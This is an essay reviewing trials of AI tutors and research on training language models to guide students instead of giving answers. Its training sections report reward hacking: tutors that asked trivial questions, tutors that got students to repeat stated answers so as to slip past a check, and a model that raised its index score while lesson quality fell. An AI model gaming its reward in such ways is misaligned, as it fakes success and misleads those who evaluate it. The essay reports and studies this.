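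OpenAI tested Study Mode on more than 300 university students preparing for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics (*New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes*, 2026). One group studied with Google Search, YouTube and similar resources, with AI summaries turned off. Two other groups used different versions of Study Mode. Each session was meant to last 40 minutes. In microeconomics, the students with Study Mode scored about 15% higher, the equivalent of 69 marks instead of 60. In neuroscience, their lead was too small to distinguish from chance.

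OpenAI says that technical problems cut into the neuroscience students' study time. That may be the whole explanation, though OpenAI has more reason to look for explanations of a disappointing result than of a good one. Another possible explanation is that economics involves more problem-solving, which a tutor can guide, while neuroscience involves more memorising. One trial with two subjects can't separate these explanations. OpenAI also reports the gain as a percentage of the score, so it can't be compared with the gains in the other trials, which are reported in standard deviations.

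The biggest test so far is in Estonia, and its results are not out. AI Leap, a national programme that began in 2025, combines a learning app, teacher training and a study of the effects (Apolitical's *AI Leap*). Researchers at the University of Tartu worked with OpenAI to make the app ask students questions instead of just answering theirs (GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*). About 20,000 students in 99% of upper secondary schools took part in the first year (Irish Examiner's *Oireachtas committee hears how Estonian schools use AI app*). The organisers are waiting for an impact study before they bring in younger pupils.

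In November 2026 OpenAI published a report on its work with governments, but it contains no learning results yet. A Korean summary, *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), gives Estonian students' ratings of the app. The 182 who replied rated it 3.07 out of 5 on average, and the share who would steer friends away from it exceeded the share who would recommend it by 27.5 percentage points. Fewer than one student in a hundred answered, so this is weak evidence even about popularity, and OpenAI warns in its report that satisfaction is no evidence of learning. The impact study will face a harder problem, because nearly every upper secondary school in Estonia is in the programme and few are left for comparison. Researchers will have to compare students within schools, or different versions of the app.

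### Against human tutors

A school with money to spare might hire human tutors instead, who can do things no chatbot does unprompted, such as noticing that a child has stopped trying. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in which Google and the British mathematics platform Eedi compared an AI with Eedi's own tutors. It ran in May and June 2025 with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five secondary schools.

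Pupils on Eedi work through short units of multiple-choice questions. When pupils in the trial got the first question of a unit wrong, some always received a fixed hint that Eedi had written for that mistake, and the others entered a text chat. The platform randomly assigned each chat to a human tutor or to LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. LearnLM's instructions were to ask questions that would lead the pupil to find the mistake. The pupil then tried the same question again, got further chances at a similar one if needed, and moved on to the next unit.

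| Share of pupils' attempts that succeeded | LearnLM, supervised | Human tutor | Fixed hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second try | 93.0% | 91.2% | 65.4% |
| Any question after the help, same unit | 95.4% | 94.9% | 86.8% |
| First question of the next unit | 66.2% | 60.7% | 56.2% |

The top two rows are weak evidence of learning, since a pupil who has just discussed a question with a tutor should be able to answer it. The bottom row is the best evidence, because the pupil had to start a new topic without help. There, LearnLM led the human tutors by 5.5 percentage points, with an interval from −1.4 to 12.4, so the two may have been equally good. Its ten-point lead over the fixed hints was much clearer. But the 165 pupils were randomly divided between hints and tutoring, and groups that small can differ in ability to begin with.

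One of 17 human tutors read each of LearnLM's messages before it went out, and could change or replace it. The tutors sent 74% of its 3,617 drafts unaltered, and when they later reviewed the ones they had changed, they found only five factual errors. The most common reason for intervening, in 44% of cases, was that the questioning had gone on too long and was exasperating the pupil. One tutor described LearnLM trying to explore further why an answer was right when the child had understood it and wanted to leave. So the trial tested a questioning tutor with a person there to stop the questions, and without that supervision many of these pupils might have given up. Eedi plans a trial in American school districts and another in Britain that will measure longer-term gains.

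*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani et al., 2026) tested 2,383 students to compare ways of tutoring for the GRE, the exam that many American graduate schools use for admissions. Students took a 27-question test in either mathematics or verbal reasoning, then spent an hour with one of 13 AI tutors in a typed chat, with a human tutor on a video call, or watching videos unrelated to the exam. Afterward they answered another 27 questions without help. Former GRE question writers wrote both tests so that the models could not have seen the questions in training.

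The students with AI gained 6.2 percentage points more than those who watched the videos, or between one and two more correct answers. They did 0.6 points worse than students with human tutors, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Northcutt and colleagues call the AI and human tutors equivalent because they counted any gap of up to 4.1 points as equivalence. That margin is generous when an hour's tutoring raises scores by only about six points. Their 90% interval falls within it, but at the unfavourable end the AI would have had about two-thirds of a human tutor's effect. The study could not establish equivalence for verbal reasoning alone.

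The comparison also rests on few human tutors, and different ones might have changed the result. After Northcutt and colleagues accounted for students sharing a tutor, the analysis had only 1.59 degrees of freedom, a measure of the independent information behind an estimate. The cost gap is much harder to dispute. The cheapest AI tutor cost about seven cents a session, while a human tutor cost roughly $75 an hour.

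These students were adults preparing for an admissions exam, and the researchers dropped sessions in which students rushed, kept switching to other tabs or showed little effort. Dropping those sessions makes sense for measuring how well a tutor can teach, but it removes the students for whom withholding answers is supposed to matter most. Northcutt and colleagues also gave their AI tutors only light instructions and didn't compare a tutor that withheld answers with one that gave them.

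### Against an AI that answers

Two experiments with university students found that an AI tutor can raise scores while answering whatever students ask. Fischer and colleagues ran one in a Berlin laboratory in February 2025. Students had 25 minutes to read a few pages of an economics textbook, then ten minutes to answer 25 multiple-choice questions, earning 25 euro cents for each correct answer. Students who had the AI from the start scored 0.34 SD higher than those who had only the text. Students who had to read for ten minutes before using it scored 0.13 SD higher than the text-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

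People who favour open access can fairly cite this experiment, but it restricted access only by delaying it. The tutor answered both groups in the same way once they had it, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of hints. The delayed group also had only 15 minutes with the AI instead of 25, and any useful tutor should help more when students have more time with it.

The other experiment is the supervised essay-writing one by Contractor and Reyes, who recruited 211 students at Middlebury College, a selective American college. Students had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write their essay, with or without AI. According to the October 2026 version of the paper, the AI group scored 0.28 SD higher on a five-question test straight afterwards. On a ten-question test about a week later they scored 0.21 SD higher, or 3.9 percentage points, with a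 p-value of 0.068. (This version also rates the essays that students wrote with AI 0.34 SD better than the others, where an earlier one found little difference.)

The later result is more trustworthy because no one broke the rules on that test, even though chance could more easily have produced it. On the first test, students in the AI group were more likely to admit breaking the rules, and leaving out everyone who admitted it cuts the gain to 0.15 SD. Students who hadn't had AI greatly overestimated how much it would have helped them, guessing a gain of 25.5 points.

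Contractor and Reyes also read the students' ChatGPT conversations. Of the students who used it, 61% only worked with the AI, mostly by asking it to explain things, 9% only had it do the work, and 27% did both. The students who only had it do the work handed in excellent essays, but had no advantage when they wrote alone a week later. There were only about six students in that group, so this is weak evidence.

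An experiment that tests whether guidance beats free answers has to give two groups the same AI and change only how it helps. Contractor and Reyes collect several such experiments, five of which also had a group without AI. Comparing the results of those five shows whether guidance produces learning or only prevents loss. Each figure is the difference from the group without AI, in standard deviations (SD), on a test that students took unaided.

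| Students and task | Answering freely | Restricted or guided | What the restriction was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 839 Turkish high-school students, mathematics | −0.19 | −0.01 | Tutor gave hints |
| 275 students in Munich, Java programming | −0.01 | −0.07 | Tutor gave step-by-step support |
| 95 undergraduates, construction engineering | +0.09 | +0.86 | Students followed a set sequence of prompts |
| 572 students in Nottingham, Esperanto | +0.04 | −0.12 | Students got written advice on using AI to learn |
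| 334 students in Berlin, economics | +0.34 | +0.13 | AI only after ten minutes' reading |

Only the trials in the Turkish and Munich rows test a tutor that withholds answers. Withholding them eliminated a loss in the Turkish trial, and there was no loss to eliminate in Munich, so neither trial suggests that it helps students learn more than they would without AI. The engineering students gained a great deal from structure, but there were only 95 of them, split into three groups. In two further experiments that Contractor and Reyes describe, written guidance raised scores by 0.22 SD compared with unguided use of the same AI, and requiring secondary pupils to take notes raised them by about 0.13 SD.

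*Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) makes the most direct comparison between hints and explained answers. The researchers recruited 400 American adults online who had just failed to write an equation for a simple fencing problem. They gave them three more and had them try each one before getting any help. In one, a dog daycare has 500 feet of fencing for a rectangular yard with a 10-foot gate that needs no fence, so the equation is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500.

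One group saw only the correct equation. A second also got a standard explanation, and a third got both plus a few sentences from an AI about their own mistake. The fourth group chatted with an AI tutor that asked questions until they found the equation themselves. One participant who had written x + 2y = 500 was first asked for the perimeter of a yard with no gate, then how the gate changed it, and found the correct equation in three more replies. If a participant still didn't have the correct equation after six replies, the tutor gave the answer.

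The questioning tutor led people to the right equation after 64% of their errors. Everyone then worked alone on harder versions of the three problems, and the questioning tutor's group scored 9 percentage points (0.24 SD) higher than the two groups given explanations. The p-value was 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Asher and colleagues had preregistered a prediction of no benefit, so they are unlikely to have tuned the analysis to find one. The groups did equally well on two other problems, one that combined several ideas and one like the problem they had failed at the start.

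These beginners found the questioning less frustrating than reading explanations, and the least prepared found it the least burdensome compared with reading them, although defenders of worked examples expect questions to overload people who don't know the method. The explanations, whether standard or personal, did not reliably help more than seeing the correct equation. With 100 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a benefit of 0.2 standard deviations, but it does not support the idea that an AI's main contribution will be a better explanation.

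The people who were questioned spent 13.3 minutes on the three problems, though, while the groups given explanations spent about seven. With the same time, those groups could have tried two or three more problems, and perhaps that extra practice with explained answers would have taught them just as much. Asher and colleagues' participants, unlike most chatbot users, also had to make an attempt before getting any help. The experiment compares two ways of responding to a mistake, so it doesn't test what happens when a student pastes in a worksheet without attempting it.

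### Why open assistants help some students and harm others

Time spent studying is probably part of the explanation, as the Chinese homework records suggest. Students in the Berlin experiment couldn't leave the study phase early, and at Middlebury both groups used about 33 of their 35 minutes. The Middlebury students who had AI spent less of the session writing and more reading and searching. But the Turkish students also practised in sessions of fixed length, and they still did worse.

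They were practising problems, which an AI can do for them, while the Berlin students were reading, and that difference may explain why they lost and the Berlin students gained. The programming trials fit this explanation less well. In Munich, students with ChatGPT did better on the 90-minute exercise but no better or worse on the test. Contractor and Reyes also describe a ten-session trial in which an AI wrote Python code for 69 beginners aged 10 to 17. They scored about the same as the group without AI on a test straight afterwards, and possibly better a week later. Perhaps, though nobody has tested this, students have to read an AI's code closely enough to make it run, which they needn't do with a line of algebra.

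This small Python trial is also evidence against the idea that age alone determines who loses ground. So are the results from Sierra Leone, where pupils aged 13 and over gained. In both cases the children were learning in an organised programme, whereas the losses in China were associated with unsupervised work. Motivation is harder to rule out as an explanation. The students in Berlin earned money for each correct answer, and those at Middlebury earned lottery tickets. The participants in Liu, Christian and colleagues' fractions experiments received the same fee however well they did, and they lost ground. But Asher and colleagues also paid a flat fee, and their participants learned more from the slower method, perhaps because the tutor started the conversation instead of waiting for a question.

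Who builds a tutor may matter as much as who uses it. The Harvard instructors wrote their tutor around their own lessons, and *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports gains from tools that university teachers designed for their classes. Some of those tools withheld final answers and others revealed worked answers on request, so the gains can't clearly be credited to either approach. A teacher who designs a tutor knows what the class will face next, information that a general chatbot lacks.

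Companies also have an interest in good results for tutors they sell. Google and OpenAI tested their own products, though Google had an outside organisation handle the tests in Sierra Leone. Independent researchers have found gains of similar size in short experiments, so commercial interest can't fully explain the gains. The effects shrink in longer trials under ordinary school conditions, where a tutor has to hold students' attention every day rather than for half an hour in a laboratory. A two-year trial of Khanmigo in 18 middle schools, which Asher and colleagues summarise, found gains of only 0.06 to 0.08 SD a year.

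The delay before the test may be the most important difference, and the least studied. In Roediger and Karpicke's experiment, rereading beat recall practice after five minutes but lost to it after a week. If guided tutoring works the same way, by making students retrieve and produce things with effort, a same-day test will understate its value against an AI that explains. The Turkish exam, the Berlin quiz and Asher and colleagues' test all took place on the same day as the practice. The guided students in Turkey might have pulled ahead of the textbook group a month later, and the Berlin students who had to read first might have overtaken the others. Middlebury's week-long delay is too short to settle the matter, and Contractor and Reyes had no guided version to compare. These same-day results should not persuade anyone who believes in desirable difficulties, but the evidence for a delayed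 advantage comes from studies of reading passages, not chatbots.

### The missing comparison

None of these trials gave school pupils either a tutor that guides or the same model set to answer and explain for a term, then tested them without it some weeks later. The Turkish trial came closest, but its guided tutor differed from the open one in several ways. It had hints from teachers as well as instructions to hold back answers, so it may have prevented the loss partly because it had better information about the problems.

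The missing trial would have to vary separately whether the AI helps before or only after the pupil has tried the problem, and whether it gives hints or a full explained solution. Designers usually make these two decisions together. Combining the choices gives four tutors, and a fifth group would practise without AI. All five groups would do the same kinds of work for the same number of minutes, so that no method could produce better results just by taking longer. The trial should include both procedures, such as solving 3(x − 4) = 18, and questions about ideas, such as which footballer is the most consistent, because the best reply may differ between them. It should test pupils on the last day and again six weeks later.

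Because the tutor is software, researchers could assign pupils individually within a class, though neighbours would see each other's screens. About 800 pupils in the four AI groups would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 SD between hints and solutions. Detecting a 0.2 SD change in that difference when pupils must try first would take about four times as many, roughly 3,100, which is fewer than the 6,000 middle-school students in Oreopoulos and colleagues' Tennessee trial. All four tutors could run on one model with different instructions, which a company with a guided tutor already in schools could write in an afternoon.

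## How a model is trained to guide instead of answer

How well a model follows an instruction to guide students depends on its training, most of which rewards it for giving answers.

### Why models answer by default

After a model has learned from text full of questions and answers, developers reward the replies that people prefer, usually judging one reply at a time. If a student sends in 3(x − 4) = 18, a full solution looks helpful at once, while a hint such as "Three times something makes 18. What is the something?" looks evasive. The hint's value appears only several messages later, when the student can solve the next equation alone. Macina and colleagues argue that scoring single replies therefore penalises a tutor for holding back the answer.

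Larger models can be worse at guiding students without giving away the answer. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) had several models tutor a simulated student in mathematics. The version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, whose count is a rough measure of its size) gave away the solution in 29% of conversations. The 72-billion-parameter version, which was much better at mathematics, did so in 61%.

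Some newer models are far better at withholding answers when told to. In a stricter test by Macina and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave away the solution in 5% of conversations and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 in 9%, but a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 did so in 98%. For the strongest models, withholding the answer is now easier than deciding what to do instead.

### Written instructions

*Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) compared how three AI tutors replied at 150 moments when students in a university chemistry course were stuck. One tutor, instructed only to act as a tutor, gave the answer directly in 51% of its replies. Another, also instructed to guide the student instead of giving the answer, never gave an answer or even a partial hint, and it asked a question in every reply.

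The course's own tutor had much longer instructions, which covered what to ask at each stage, how to treat wrong answers and when to give more specific hints. It gave direct answers in 19% of replies and mixed questions, hints, corrections and encouragement in 51 combinations, compared with three for the tutor told only to avoid answers. When a student thought that the average atomic mass of a mixture of two isotopes was greater than the mass of either, that tutor asked how to write the two fractions as algebra. The course's tutor explained that a weighted average has to lie between the two masses, then asked how to use that. Some of the difference may come from the models, because the course's tutor ran on GPT-4o and the other two on the newer GPT-5.6.

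Long instructions still didn't make the course's tutor adapt well to students who stayed stuck. Across 1,260 real sessions, 40% of students gave a fully correct reply right after first getting stuck, but only 19% did once they had been stuck for six messages or more. After a scripted question failed, 28% of students recovered when the tutor asked another scripted question, and 40% did when it addressed their mistake instead. The tutor addressed the mistake in only 88 cases, so the true gap could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 23 points. The tutor may also have corrected mistakes mainly when students were already close. A fifth of sessions ended early, and in those the tutor kept returning to conceptual questions the students couldn't answer.

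### Learning from tutoring dialogues

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples. For a tutor, the examples are conversations, and the model learns to predict each tutor message from everything before it. Transcripts of good tutoring are scarce, so researchers often generate them. SocraticLM, for example, learned from 35,000 conversations generated by AI models.

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on conversations that AI judges had approved. The model then gave away solutions in 36% of conversations, up from 29%. Its score fell from 87% to 80% on a set of school math word problems and from 75% to 66% on harder problems. It got better at locating students' mistakes, but a tutor that can't solve the problem will sometimes tell students to fix work that was already right.

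*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a review of 88 studies, concludes that fine-tuning teaches a model the form of tutoring but not how to weigh tutoring's competing goals. The model is also trained only on finished conversations, in which someone else wrote the tutor's earlier messages. If its own clumsy question confuses a student, it may have seen nothing similar in training.

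Fine-tuning can still be a useful first step. In *PEARL*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 on conversations in which another model acted as the tutor, then trained it further by reinforcement learning. Its score for avoiding leakage rose from 41 to 77 out of 100 over the two stages combined, so the result doesn't show how much the fine-tuning contributed.

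### Rewarding what the student can do afterwards

In reinforcement learning, the model practises, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. A tutor needs thousands of practice conversations, many of them bad, so researchers use another language model as the student. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3.1, in its 8-billion-parameter version, and 10,000 mathematics problems that it could solve between 1% and 60% of the time. Training on each problem went like this:

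1. The tutor and the simulated student held eight separate conversations about it, of up to 16 messages each.
2. After each conversation, the student attempted the same problem several times with the conversation still in view.
3. AI judges read the conversation and rejected it if the tutor had leaked the solution or been unhelpful.
4. A formula turned the results into one reward, and training made the tutor's messages in the higher-scoring conversations more likely.

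The formula is

r = r_sol + (r_ped − 1) × λ

where

- r is the reward for the whole conversation;
- r_sol is the share of the student's attempts that were correct afterwards, from 0 to 1;
- r_ped is 1 if every judge accepts the conversation and 0 if any judge rejects it;
- λ (lambda) is the penalty for a rejected conversation, a number of zero or more that the developer chooses.

The reward is r_sol if all the judges accept the conversation and r_sol − λ if any judge rejects it.

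Suppose the tutor tells the student that x = 10. The student copies it and is right every time, so r_sol is 1, but the judges reject the conversation, so the reward is 1 − λ. If the tutor instead gives hints, the judges accept the conversation, and the student then succeeds 60% of the time, the reward is 0.6. Guiding gets a higher reward than telling only if 0.6 > 1 − λ, which means λ > 0.4.

The threshold depends on the problem. If hints work only 20% of the time, λ has to exceed 0.8. With λ at 0.5, the best policy is to guide students through the easier problems and give them the answers to the hard ones. The threshold also rises when the judges miss leaks. If they catch only four out of five, telling earns 1 − 0.8λ on average, and in the 60% example λ has to exceed 0.5.

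Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained the tutor with several values of λ and tested each version on 500 new problems. They measured the gain as the percentage-point rise in the simulated student's success rate.

| λ | Gain | Conversations with a leaked solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
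| 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

With no penalty, the tutor learned to give the answer nine times in ten. With the largest penalty, it almost stopped, and the student still gained nearly twice as much as with the untrained tutor. The results between 0.75 and 1.25 go up and down, which suggests that chance in training matters too, so a developer can't set leakage precisely by choosing λ. (Who should choose it is a separate question.)

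The tutor lost less of its mathematical ability than the fine-tuned version did. One version of the tutor fell from 75% to 74% on the harder problems. But on MathTutorBench, which tests both solving and tutoring, the tutor trained with λ at 0.75 fell from 0.87 to 0.79 in problem-solving accuracy.

The gain is a doubtful measure because the student attempted a problem it had just discussed and could reread everything the tutor had said. A tutor could therefore raise r_sol by giving away parts of the solution. Some versions of the tutor with a low penalty asked questions such as "2+3=?", which left the student almost nothing to work out.

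### A new problem, with the tutor's messages hidden

In October 2026 Macina and colleagues published a redesign called Eduardo, which tests the simulated student on a new problem that needs the same method. After a conversation about 3(x − 4) = 18, for example, the student might get 5(x + 2) = 35. The program also replaces everything the tutor said with "(hidden)", so the student sees only its own messages. It can no longer see a tutor's instruction to "divide both sides by 3", but if it wrote "I divided by 3 because the bracket was multiplied by 3", it can use that on the new equation.

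The reward starts from the gain as a share of the possible gain. A student who solves 25% of such problems before the conversation and 40% after it has gained 15 points out of a possible 75, so the reward is 0.2, less a deduction if the tutor was long-winded. The conversation also has to pass two checks by an AI judge:

- **Correctness.** The tutor must say nothing false and must not leave a student's mistake uncorrected.
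- **No handover.** The tutor must not give the final answer before the student has reached it, lay out the whole solution, or name the key method before the student has tried anything.

A conversation that fails either check gets −0.2, however well the student does. A solution phrased as a question, such as "Could you divide by 3 to get x − 4 = 6, and then add 4?", would still fail. There is no longer a λ to tune, because a conversation that the judge passes but that teaches nothing scores 0. But someone still has to define what counts as handing over the solution, and that definition now largely controls the trade-off that λ used to set.

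The checks still made a difference under the new test, even though telling the student about the old equation doesn't give it the answer to the new one. Macina and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter tutor without the checks, and it handed over the solution in 61% of conversations, compared with 31% with them. The simulated student's gain was almost the same, 0.23 without the checks and 0.25 with them. Handing over the solution no longer raised the tutor's reward, but it didn't lower it either, so training did not discourage it. The researchers trained each version only once, at the smallest size, so the exact figures could easily shift.

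The hidden messages also left a loophole. During development, some tutors learned to state the answer and ask the student to repeat it, which put it in the student's own messages. The researchers read conversations to look for such tricks, and the correctness check now rejects them.

Training changed the 27-billion-parameter tutor's behaviour but left its leakage at 9%. In a test that replays moments from real tutoring sessions, guiding questions rose from 23% to 41% of its moves, requests to justify an answer rose from 9% to 22%, and explanations fell from 19% to 4%. When a student had to say which of two number sequences was arithmetic, the untrained model explained the difference, while the trained one asked the student to explain it.

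The model also stopped giving students problems to solve on their own. A good tutor at some point says "now try one without me", but each training conversation covered one problem and ended in a test, so the model was never rewarded for withdrawing help. A tutor trained this way would still be asking good questions on the tenth equation, when the student should be solving it alone. Rewarding the model over several problems might fix this, but would require much longer training conversations.

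In a large model, good instructions can work as well as this training. In the same replay test, when both models had simple instructions, the trained tutor scored 0.76 at avoiding too much help and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.67. When the instructions spelled out what the judge would look for, Claude scored 0.97 and the trained tutor 0.86. Knowing the criteria in advance makes the test easier, but a school's own instructions could describe good tutoring in just as much detail. Training matters more for small models, which are cheaper to run and worse at following instructions.

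### How far to trust a simulated student

Llama doesn't learn anything in these conversations because its weights stay fixed. Its "learning" is whatever the preceding text helps it do next. It also can't get bored. The trained 27-billion-parameter tutor averaged 9.5 messages per conversation, up from 7.1 before training, and 47% of its conversations reached the turn limit, compared with 18% or less before. A real pupil would often have lost patience by then, as some did with Google's LearnLM in the British trial.

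Most simulated students are language models instructed to act like a learner, and they imitate real pupils poorly. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared simulations with real middle-school pupils in online mathematics tutoring. When a real pupil made a mistake, GPT-4.1 playing the pupil made the same mistake 2% of the time. Smaller models fine-tuned on real conversations did so 5% to 8% of the time. A tutor that has practised on unrealistic mistakes may be bad at spotting the ones real pupils make. Macina and colleagues use a weak model that makes its own mistakes instead of acting like a pupil, but it may not get 3(x − 4) wrong in the way a twelve-year-old does.

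Simulations can improve when researchers have records of individual learners. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StudentSim*, trained a separate simulator for each of 60 people learning chess, English or mathematics. In chess, the simulators predicted the player's actual move 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 imitating the same person. When a coach's advice pointed towards a move, the simulators chose it 91% of the time, but this doesn't show that the real players would have done so. Expert players rated the advice of a chess tutor trained with one of these simulators above that of a tutor trained with a GPT-5.4 simulator. This is encouraging, but their ratings don't measure learners' progress.

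### When a teaching score rises and teaching gets worse

The scores also come from models, and they depend heavily on what the judge counts as a leak, so leakage rates from different studies can't be compared directly. The untrained 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 leaked solutions in 29% of conversations in the 2025 study and in 93% under the stricter 2026 rules. The tutor produced by the 2025 study leaked in 83% under the 2026 rules, so most of its apparent restraint depended on the older test.

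Benchmarks that compare models with teachers need similar care. In 89% of comparisons on MathTutorBench, a scoring model rated the trained 27-billion-parameter tutor's next message higher than the one the human teacher had written. This isn't evidence that pupils would learn more from the tutor's message. On conversations from the platform Eedi, the same tutor scored slightly lower after training than before.

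In *The learner who does not learn*, Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026) show how badly this kind of training can go. They built an index, from −1 to +1, of how well a lesson plan suits a particular learner. Each plan had five activities, and the index averaged separate scores for the choices in each one. They then fine-tuned a model to score well on the index. On the 30 cases where the original plans had scored worst, the index rose from 0.05 to 0.42. But 31 trained educators, who didn't know which plans had changed, rated the new plans 3.0 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.5 for the originals.

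The fine-tuned model had learned to repeat the same activity. If guided practice scores 0.6 for a beginner, an explanation 0.4 and an independent problem 0.1, a sensible plan with one explanation, three rounds of practice and one independent problem averages 0.46, while five rounds of guided practice average 0.6. Repetition scored highest because the index was based on the learner's level at the start and didn't account for improvement. Independent work disappeared from Eduardo's teaching for much the same reason, since its reward didn't account for students who no longer need help.

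The study shows that a score built from respectable theories of learning can rise while the teaching gets worse, a decline that only the human ratings revealed. The vague stock descriptions that came with the new plans probably lowered those ratings as well. The index also hadn't matched the educators' ratings even before training, partly because the educators gave nearly every plan a 4 or 5, so the study isn't good evidence that an accurate measure becomes inaccurate when a model trains on it.

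### A test on real pupils

Of the 88 studies that Adak and colleagues reviewed, 10 measured what people had learned, and one tested whether the learning lasted or carried over to new material. The two Zurich tutors, from 2025 and 2026, have taught only simulated students. Google has tried LearnLM with real pupils, but compared it with human tutors and fixed hints, not with an ordinary model, so the trial couldn't show what the special training had added.

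A good model for such a test is a trial that trained an algorithm to choose practice problems rather than a chatbot to guide students. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-month Python course in ten Taipei high schools. Every student had the same chatbot, with instructions to avoid giving answers until the student had made a real effort. Each student was randomly assigned to get practice problems either in a fixed order or from the algorithm, which used the student's code and chatbot conversations to choose the difficulty of the next problem. The 770 students in the analysis took a written exam in person without AI, and outside graders marked it. The students with the algorithm scored 0.15 SD higher. The researchers preregistered their plan. They excluded students who had dropped out or whom they had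 flagged for cheating, and dropout was similar in both groups.

This trial changed one thing and kept the chatbot the same, whereas a trial of tutor training should vary only the chatbot. Every pupil should get the same problems and the same underlying model, with special training added to the model for one group and only careful written instructions for the other. Without that comparison, a school can't tell whether the training it pays for works better than a prompt. If the difference were also 0.15 SD, the trial would need about 700 pupils in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. A second exam some weeks later would matter more here than in most trials, because a tutor that never withdraws its help could look good while pupils are using it and worse once they have stopped.

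The researchers should also record when pupils give up on a conversation, and test both tutors on the simulated students beforehand. In Macina and colleagues' tests, every competent tutor produced a simulated gain between 0.19 and 0.29, a narrow range for choosing between them. If the tutor that did better with the students simulated by Llama also did better with the pupils, developers would have some reason to trust the simulation. With only two tutors, though, the results could match by luck, and it would take several trials to be sure.

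## Whether students use the help, and what homework and exams can do

Better training doesn't help a student who never talks to the tutor. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) tested Khanmigo, the guided tutor Khan Academy launched in 2023, over two school years in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. Nearly every student tried it, but most then left it alone, even when they were getting questions wrong.

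### Khanmigo in remedial mathematics

The county gives students who are behind in math a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes, in groups of about four to eight. In each school, Oreopoulos and Low randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend those sessions on Khan Academy exercises, with Khanmigo in a chat window. The other grades kept their usual mix of small-group teaching, worksheets and, in 14 of the 18 schools, practice software without a chatbot.

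Students in the chosen grades gained about 0.06 SD more over a school year, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. The estimate was 0.02 SD in the first year, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.08 SD in the second, when students practised more, though the difference between the years could be due to chance.

These averages include students who caught up and left the remedial sessions, about two in five by the final term. Crediting the whole second-year gain to the students still in the sessions gives 0.14 SD. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Sal Khan, who founded and runs Khan Academy, wants readers to anchor on that number. It is probably a little high, because the calculation assumes that students who left kept none of the benefit. The test also determines which exercises Khan Academy gives each student, so the practice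 closely matches the test. Tennessee's state test doesn't determine the exercises, but Oreopoulos and Low had not yet added its results in August 2026.

The trial can't directly show how much of the gain came from the AI, because no group had Khan Academy without Khanmigo. Oreopoulos and Low use a separate study of the platform without AI, which found that an hour of practice produced a gain of 0.0047 SD on average and 0.0086 SD in the classrooms that used it best. Students in the Khanmigo grades logged about 10.8 hours in the second year, so practice alone should have produced a gain of 0.05 to 0.09 SD, and their actual gain was 0.08 SD.

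*Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either* (Barshay, 2026) concludes that the AI added nothing to Khan Academy practice. That goes slightly further than the evidence, because the separate study found that weaker students gain less per hour, yet the students using Khanmigo were all behind and still gained at a rate near the top of the range. Khanmigo may have contributed a little, and so may having an adult in the room, the explanation Oreopoulos and Low prefer.

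The tutor can't have contributed much, because students rarely used it. For the second year the researchers matched 563 students' messages to their exercise records. The median student wrote to Khanmigo on a third of the days they practised, and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. (A session runs from the start of one exercise to the start of the next.) What they sent was mostly short:

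| Kind of message | Share |
|---|---|
| Bare answer to one of Khanmigo's questions | 39.4% |
| Click on a suggested prompt, such as a request for help | 24.2% |
| Mathematical question or step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Minimal reply, such as "idk", or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Off-task, such as a request for a joke | 9.3% |

Bare answers from students aren't necessarily a bad sign, since a tutor that asks how many degrees an angle has should expect a number. Requests for answers are more revealing. One student told Khanmigo to give the solution because the question was already wrong and there was no point in redoing it. That reasoning is hard to fault if the question no longer counted for anything.

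The message records show no detectable change after 29 January 2026, when Khan Academy made the chat window open by itself. Until then students had to click to open it, which had seemed to be the obstacle to using it. Khan Academy has since redesigned Khanmigo to step in throughout practice, but only after the trial's last sessions. Khan told the education news site Chalkbeat that the results highlighted "how much motivation matters".

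### Clicking through to the answer

Students exploited tutoring software long before it could hold a conversation. *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (Baker, Corbett and colleagues, 2004) describes students who "game the system", getting right answers by exploiting the software's help and feedback instead of working on the problem, for instance by clicking through every hint. Of the off-task behaviours in those classrooms, gaming was the most strongly associated with poor learning. How often students gamed the system predicted their final test scores about as well as their prior knowledge did.

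*Why Students Engage in Gaming the System Behavior in Interactive Learning Environments* estimates that 10% to 40% of students gamed the system at least some of the time. *The Help Tutor Roll Aleven McLaren*, a project page from the learning-science centre LearnLab, cites a 2006 analysis by Vincent Aleven and colleagues in which 30% of students' actions were help requests made in runs too fast for anyone to have read the hints.

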